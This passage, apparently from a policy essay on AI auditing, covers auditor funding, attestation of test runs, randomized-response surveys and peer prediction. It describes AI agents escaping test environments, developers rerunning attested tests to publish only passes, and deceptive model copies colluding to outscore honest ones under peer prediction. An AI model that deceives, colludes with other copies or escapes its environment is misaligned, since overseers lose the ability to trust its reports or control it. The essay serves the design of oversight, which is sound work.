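Developers could still pay for audits without choosing the auditor. Suppose five developers each pay $1 million a year into a fund, and a public body uses the fund to hire an auditor for each developer's level 2 audit. Each developer would pay about as much as if it had hired the auditor itself, but an auditor wouldn't lose the next contract for reporting a serious fault. Taxpayers could fund the audits instead, but they would then be paying to check companies that can easily afford it.

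Random assignment of auditors would be harder in AI than in Gujarat, where the experiment could draw on dozens of certified firms doing similar work. Few organisations can assess the most advanced models, and an auditor that moves between competing developers learns secrets that their rivals would like to know. A fund might have to choose from a short list and assign the same auditor to a developer more often than is ideal.

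The experiment also can't show how much separate payment would help on its own, because Gujarat introduced it together with better pay, random assignment and repeat measurements. A law that required separate payment but not repeat measurements would rely on a combination that nobody tested there.

### Proof that a test ran

Attestation reduces how much a reader has to trust the person running a test. It uses protected hardware or a cryptographic proof to show that a stated test ran on a stated model and produced a stated result. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype with a trusted execution environment, a shielded part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. It works like this:

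1. The hardware produces a signed statement of the software it has loaded, which the developer and the auditor each check.
2. The developer sends its model in encrypted form, and the auditor sends the test questions and the code that runs them in the same way. Neither can read the other's material.
3. The hardware runs the test and releases one overall score.
4. It signs a record that links the score to the model, the code and the questions. The record identifies each by its hash, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes.
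5. The record goes into a public log. When customers use the model later, they can get a signed reply showing that the model answering them has the same hash as the one that took the test.

This way, the developer doesn't have to hand over its model, and the auditor doesn't have to reveal questions that the developer could train the model to answer. The records would also reveal honest mistakes, such as a developer releasing an untested version.

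The prototype was slow and expensive. It ran a compressed version of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on ordinary processors. Using these processors cost about 22 times as much as using a graphics chip, and the protected environment roughly doubled that cost. Schnabl and colleagues expect that graphics chips with built-in protection could cut the total overhead to about five times. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried a related system on such chips, but only with small models that were not in commercial use.

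A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a calculation gave a certain result, without revealing the inputs. It does not rely on protected hardware, but Schnabl and colleagues note that it is even slower, by orders of magnitude.

Anyone relying on protected hardware has to trust its manufacturer, and researchers have found ways to attack several such systems. Running the same test on hardware from different makers would make a false result harder to produce, but it would also give attackers more chances to steal the model, because they would need to break into only one of the systems.

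Compression creates another gap, because the hardware can prove that the small model came from the full one but not that the two behave alike. The compressed Llama answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the full version. The two produced harmful replies at similar rates, 2.4% and 2.6%, but a developer could not assume that compression would preserve every dangerous ability equally well.

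Attestation also can't show that the test was a good one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of models are dangerous, 98% of safe models pass the test, and developers whose models fail claim a pass 30% of the time. The table shows the chance that a model is dangerous when its developer reports a pass.

| | Dangerous models pass 70% of the time | Dangerous models pass 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
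| The developer's word alone | 8% | 4% |
| Attested result | 7% | 0.6% |

Attestation makes little difference to the weak test, because a dangerous model will usually pass it even if its developer is honest. With the strong test, attestation cuts the remaining risk by a factor of six, because a dangerous model almost never passes unless its developer lies.

A developer could also run an attested test many times and publish only the best score. If a model had a 20% chance of passing each run by luck, ten runs would produce at least one genuine, signed pass 89% of the time. Auditors can prevent this by requiring the developer to announce each test in advance and to log every run. They would also need other evidence, such as records of computing use, to find models that the developer never submitted for testing.

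Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use an attestation in court to prove that the software running during a crash had passed its audit. In the pharmacy case, an attestation could show that the agent that filled the patient's order was the one that passed the dosing test. The patient's lawyer could still ask whether that test included any tenfold overdoses.

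## Drawing information from reports no one can check

An auditor needs a record to inspect, and many lapses leave none. If a pharmacist alone on a night shift releases the agent's orders without reading its dose warnings, nobody else may know. A regulator can still learn something by asking, either by letting people answer without incriminating themselves or by paying them according to how their answers relate to other people's. Both methods are mathematically sound, but their results in practice have been mixed.

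### Letting chance choose the question

*Randomized Response* (Warner, 1965) proposed a survey in which the interviewer never learns which statement a person is answering. Suppose a regulator asks 1,000 pharmacists whether they skipped a dose check last month. Each pharmacist, out of the interviewer's sight, spins a spinner that has a 70% chance of landing on "I skipped the check" and a 30% chance of landing on "I did not skip the check". The pharmacist then answers only "yes" or "no" to that statement.

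A "yes" can come from someone who skipped the check and got the first statement, or from someone who didn't and got the second. If π is the share who skipped the check and p is the chance of getting the first statement, the share of "yes" answers, λ, is:

λ = πp + (1 − π)(1 − p)

Rearranging gives the share who skipped:

π = (λ − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

If 40% answer "yes", the estimated share who skipped the check is (0.40 − 0.30) / 0.40, or 25%. Since 30% would answer "yes" even if nobody had skipped it, only the excess over 30% is evidence of skipped checks.

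This privacy makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 honest answers, it typically misses the true rate by about 3.9 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for a direct question answered honestly by everyone. The regulator would need to survey eight times as many pharmacists to match the direct question's precision. But if three in ten of those who skipped the check would deny it when asked directly, the direct survey would give about 17.5% instead of 25%, however many people it covered. The randomised survey is then about twice as accurate, provided that the privacy persuades people to be honest. Warner stressed that the gains depend on how much cooperation the method actually achieves.

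The method also needs large groups. If a regulator asked ten AI developers whether they had concealed an incident, the typical error would be about 39 percentage points. The regulator could learn more by surveying the thousands of people who work for those developers.

One person's answer reveals little. A pharmacist who skipped the check answers "yes" 70% of the time, and one who didn't answers "yes" 30% of the time, so a "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 2.3. A "yes" therefore raises the chance that the pharmacist skipped the check from 25% to 44%, and a "no" lowers it to about 13%. Utrecht University's *Randomized Response* describes individual answers as having "no meaning", but that is strictly true only if the spinner is equally likely to land on either statement.

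A court deciding whether one pharmacist was negligent could do little with a 44% chance that the pharmacist skipped the check. If more than 30% of pharmacists skipped checks, the chance for one who answered "yes" would exceed one half, but mainly because of what other pharmacists did. People would also stop answering honestly if their answers were used in lawsuits. A regulator can act without knowing who skipped the check, because a rate of 25% is reason enough to redesign the warning or inspect more pharmacies.

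Other versions replace the spinner with a fact that the researchers don't know. DRZE's *Randomized response*, from a German bioethics centre, describes a survey on doping in which people whose mothers were born between January and April answered "yes" whether or not they had doped. If a third of mothers were born in those months and half of the participants answered "yes", the doping rate would be 25%. The drawback is that a clean athlete whose mother was born in March has to give the answer that suggests guilt.

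### False admissions

Researchers have usually tested these methods by asking one group directly and another indirectly, and treating the higher estimate as the better one. This "more is better" test assumes that people falsely deny things but never falsely admit them. Wolter and Diekmann point out in *False Positives and the "More-Is-Better" Assumption in Sensitive Question Research* that the indirect methods can count innocent respondents as guilty.

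Carelessness alone can cause this. Suppose no pharmacist skipped the check, but 10% of them misunderstood the instructions and answered at random. The share of "yes" answers would rise from 30% to 32%, and the formula would give an estimate that 5% had skipped it. Random answers pull the estimate towards 50%, so they distort estimates of rare behaviour most. A true rate of 25% would be estimated as 27.5%, and a true rate of 1% as about 6%.

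The crosswise model is meant to make answering less awkward. Respondents see a sensitive question and a harmless one together, and state only whether their two answers are the same or different, so nobody has to say "yes" to either. The model has had successes, including a test on a trait whose true frequency researchers already knew, where its estimate was right and the estimate from a direct question was far too low. But Höglinger and Diekmann (2017), in *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research*, found false positives that undermine the model.

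Without an outside record, researchers often can't tell whether respondents were more honest or merely careless. In *Controlling social desirability bias*, an extended version of the crosswise model gave significantly higher estimates of Islamophobia on campus than a direct question did, but the researchers concluded that their data could not show which was the case.

The best test compares each person's answer with what that person is known to have done. *Evaluating Sensitive Question Techniques* prefers this test because it can detect false admissions as well as false denials, but describes it as very difficult to carry out. A regulator that could do it routinely would have little need for the survey. It is easier to add a question about something that nobody can have done, such as skipping a check that the pharmacy hasn't introduced yet. An estimate well above zero on that question would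 show how many false admissions to expect on the others.

### List questions for language models

A list question hides a sensitive answer inside a count. One group of pharmacists sees four harmless statements, such as "I cycle to work", and the other group sees the same four plus "I skipped a dose check last month". Everyone reports only how many statements are true of them. If the averages are 1.90 and 2.15, about 25% skipped a check. The protection fails for anyone who answers "five", because that count reveals that they skipped a check.

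Blandfort and Pawar tried this on six small and mid-sized language models, to see whether a deniable question would get better predictions of their misconduct than a direct one. They used it on four of their nine tests of behaviour, including the airline and forbidden-tool tests. They ran each list 100 times, and the method accounted for about half of all the questions they asked to get predictions. The correlation between the resulting estimates and the models' behaviour was 0.00, with a margin of error from −0.09 to +0.10.

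Deniability helps a reporter who knows the truth and fears the consequences of telling it. These models seem to have known little about their own rates, since they also predicted their behaviour poorly when shown the exact test questions. A list question might work better for a secret written in the model's instructions, but Blandfort and Pawar did not test this. Randomised response has the further problem that a model, unlike a pharmacist with a spinner, usually has no private place to make the draw, because its operator can read the text it generates.

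### Paying reporters to predict one another

Peer prediction rewards people for answering honestly. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, designed it for situations such as product reviews, where nobody can check what a reviewer experienced. It works because one reviewer's honest report helps to predict another's.

In their numerical example, good and poor products are equally common. A good product gives 85% of users a good experience, and a poor one 45%. The same numbers can apply to two engineers, Reyes and Cole, who separately test one pharmacy agent and each report "sound" or "faulty".

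Suppose Reyes finds a fault. That makes it more likely that the agent is poor, but even a poor agent often passes, so there is still a 54% chance that Cole will report "sound". If the regulator simply paid the engineers for agreeing, Reyes would expect to earn more by hiding the fault.

Under peer prediction, the regulator uses Reyes's report to calculate how likely Cole is to give each answer. Once Cole has reported, Reyes's score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the regulator had assigned to Cole's actual answer. If Cole is honest, Reyes can expect these scores after finding a fault:

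| Reyes's report | Probability assigned to Cole reporting "sound" | Score if Cole reports "sound" | Score if Cole reports "faulty" | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Faulty" (true) | 54% | −0.62 | −0.78 | −0.69 |
| "Sound" (false) | 71% | −0.34 | −1.24 | −0.75 |

The false report scores better if Cole reports "sound", but so much worse if he reports "faulty" that an honest report scores higher on average. The regulator can add a constant to every score so that nobody has to pay, and Reyes doesn't have to do the calculation herself.

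The reward for honesty is small, though, because the two averages differ by less than 0.07 points. Miller and colleagues point out that larger payments can outweigh a conflict of interest, but if Reyes stood to gain $500 by passing the agent, the regulator would have to pay more than $7,000 per point. It would also have to know how often good and poor agents pass. It could get such figures from past ratings for restaurants, but not for a new kind of AI failure.

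Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, does not require the organiser to know such figures. Each person answers the question and also predicts how others will answer. The scoring rewards accurate predictions and answers that are "surprisingly common", meaning more common than people predicted.

Suppose a regulator asks engineers whether they have ever signed off a test they did not run. If 25% say "yes" and they typically predicted 15%, each "yes" scores ln(25/15), or 0.51, and each "no" scores ln(75/85), or −0.13. The method relies on people treating their own experience as a clue to everyone else's. An engineer who has done this will tend to think it is more common than others realise, and so will expect an honest "yes" to score well.

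*Trick or Treat*, by Gao, Mao and colleagues, describes a 2012 survey that asked psychologists about their own questionable research practices. Those who answered under the truth serum admitted to more of these practices than a control group did. This is also a "more is better" result, since nobody had a record of what the psychologists had done.

### Collusion and shared errors

Peer prediction makes honesty the best choice for Reyes only if she expects Cole to be honest. If the two engineers agreed always to report "sound", each would score −0.34 every time, compared with an average of about −0.63 if both reported honestly. Neither could score higher by breaking the agreement alone.

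People find such agreements even when they can't talk to each other. In 2014 Gao and colleagues recruited more than 3,000 people online for a game in which each player secretly received one of two kinds of sweet and told a clown which kind they had. The clown paid them according to how their claims compared. Under one payment rule, players who all claimed to have the same sweet earned $1.50 or $1.20 a round, depending on the sweet, and players who all told the truth earned an average of $0.91. Most groups settled on naming the same sweet whatever they had received. Other payment rules made this unprofitable, but they didn't make players truthful.

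Most players told the truth without peer prediction, so the payments made the reports worse. But the players had no other reason to lie, and the instructions presented false claims as acceptable. A developer hiding an incident already has a strong reason to lie, so the harm Gao and colleagues found may not carry over to safety reports. The game is also not evidence that peer prediction would help.

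Miller and colleagues suggested several defences. With at least three reporters, the organiser can fund each one's payment from another's, so that they can't all profit from colluding. It can wait until all the reports are in and then choose at random which ones to compare, and it can send an outside expert to check suspicious patterns. The last defence works only if an expert can sometimes check the facts.

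Lehmann (2024) reviewed more than 25 schemes for rewarding truthful answers and found that evidence of their effect on honesty was limited and generally weak. Many were too complicated to explain to participants, and the incentive works only on someone who understands or trusts it.

Copies of one AI model can agree without colluding because they can make the same errors. Suppose a reviewing model passes 99% of sound agents and 40% of faulty ones. If 20% of agents are faulty, one pass lowers the chance that a particular agent is faulty to about 9%. A second pass would lower it to about 4% if the second reviewer's errors were independent, but would leave it at about 9% if the second reviewer were a copy that made exactly the same errors. Peer prediction would still reward both copies highly, because each copy's report perfectly predicts the other's. Models from different developers may also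 share errors, as the smaller models' similar self-descriptions in Blandfort and Pawar's study suggest.

### Peer prediction with language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) used peer prediction to train and compare language models without giving the scorer any correct answers. Several models answer the same question. A separate model, the expert, estimates how likely one model's answer is before and after seeing another model's answer. That other model scores higher the more its answer helps the expert predict the first model's answer.

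The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers that had scored well. This restored most of its lost accuracy, even though the expert model used in the scoring had only 135 million parameters. Retraining on grades from an AI judge with 7 billion parameters worked less well.

Peer prediction detected deception better when the expert was much weaker than the models it scored. Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror. A juror who can't work out the answer alone has to rely on the testimony, so a misleading witness does more damage and gets a lower score. The researchers saw the same trend with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback.

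The method was far from reliable on single questions. In direct comparisons between an honest and a deceptive version of the same model, the honest version scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models, when guessing would give 50%. Averaged over whole subjects, scores correlated strongly with accuracy in mathematics (about 0.80) but not in the humanities (about 0.02). On general knowledge the correlation was −0.56, so the less accurate models tended to score higher.

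Collusion remained a problem. In groups of four copies of one model, judged by an expert model with 7 billion parameters, deceptive copies scored lower than honest ones when only one copy was deceptive, but higher when two or three were. A much smaller expert was less vulnerable to this. Qiu and colleagues' proof that honesty is the better strategy covers only a model that deceives alone, and they leave deception by a group as an open problem. They also suggest choosing the expert by testing several on questions with known answers, so the method still depends on having some answers that can be checked.

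Their questions also had answers that any capable model might know. Peer prediction is less useful when a report concerns something that only the reporter saw. Two pilots on one flight can both report a missed instruction, and two teams at a developer may both see an escaped agent. An agent that worked alone has no peer whose report would help predict its own.

### Conditions for using an unverifiable report

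A regulator that cannot check a report can still make it more informative through the way it asks for it. Suppose it wants to know how often AI agents escape their developers' test environments. It should set the questions before anyone knows the answers, because a developer that writes its own questions can choose those it answers well. "How many times did an agent reach the internet without permission between January and June?" is better than "Were your tests secure?", provided that the regulator also defines an escape. A shared definition would also help show whether OpenAI's public count of incidents and the larger count in California's complaint covered the same things. The regulator should also allow the answer "we did not look", which otherwise gets confused with "none".

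The regulator should question people who might know different things separately, and collect all the answers before any of them sees another's. At OpenAI, separate answers might have exposed the gap between what one team saw in late May and what the company's leaders understood in July. With AI systems, the regulator should ask each question in a new conversation and use models from more than one developer, since copies of the same model add little evidence.

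Asking the same questions again later, in a different order, can catch answers made up on the spot. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer that invented its figures changes them 40% of the time when asked again, and one that took them from a log changes them 5% of the time. A changed answer is then eight times as likely if the figures were invented, and would raise a 20% suspicion of invention to 67%. An unchanged answer would lower it only to about 14%. Repeating the questions won't expose a rehearsed lie or a sincere error.

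The regulator should also mix in questions whose answers it can check against cloud bills, victims' logs or staff rosters. Accurate answers to these make the developer's other answers more credible only if the developer can't tell which questions the regulator can check. If it can tell, it can answer those carefully and mislead on the others. Errors are informative either way, because a developer that gets a checkable date wrong has probably been careless elsewhere.

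Finally, developers should face consequences for a false report if the truth comes out later. This requires the regulator to keep signed and dated answers. In the earlier example, 60% of developers that had an incident reported "none", so a report of "none" lowered the probability that a developer had had an incident only from 20% to about 13%. If the risk of later contradiction cut that 60% to 20%, the same report would lower the probability to about 5%, even though the regulator still could not check any single answer when it arrived. Developers should also be able to correct an old answer with little or no penalty before anyone else discovers the error, or they will have a reason to keep defending it.
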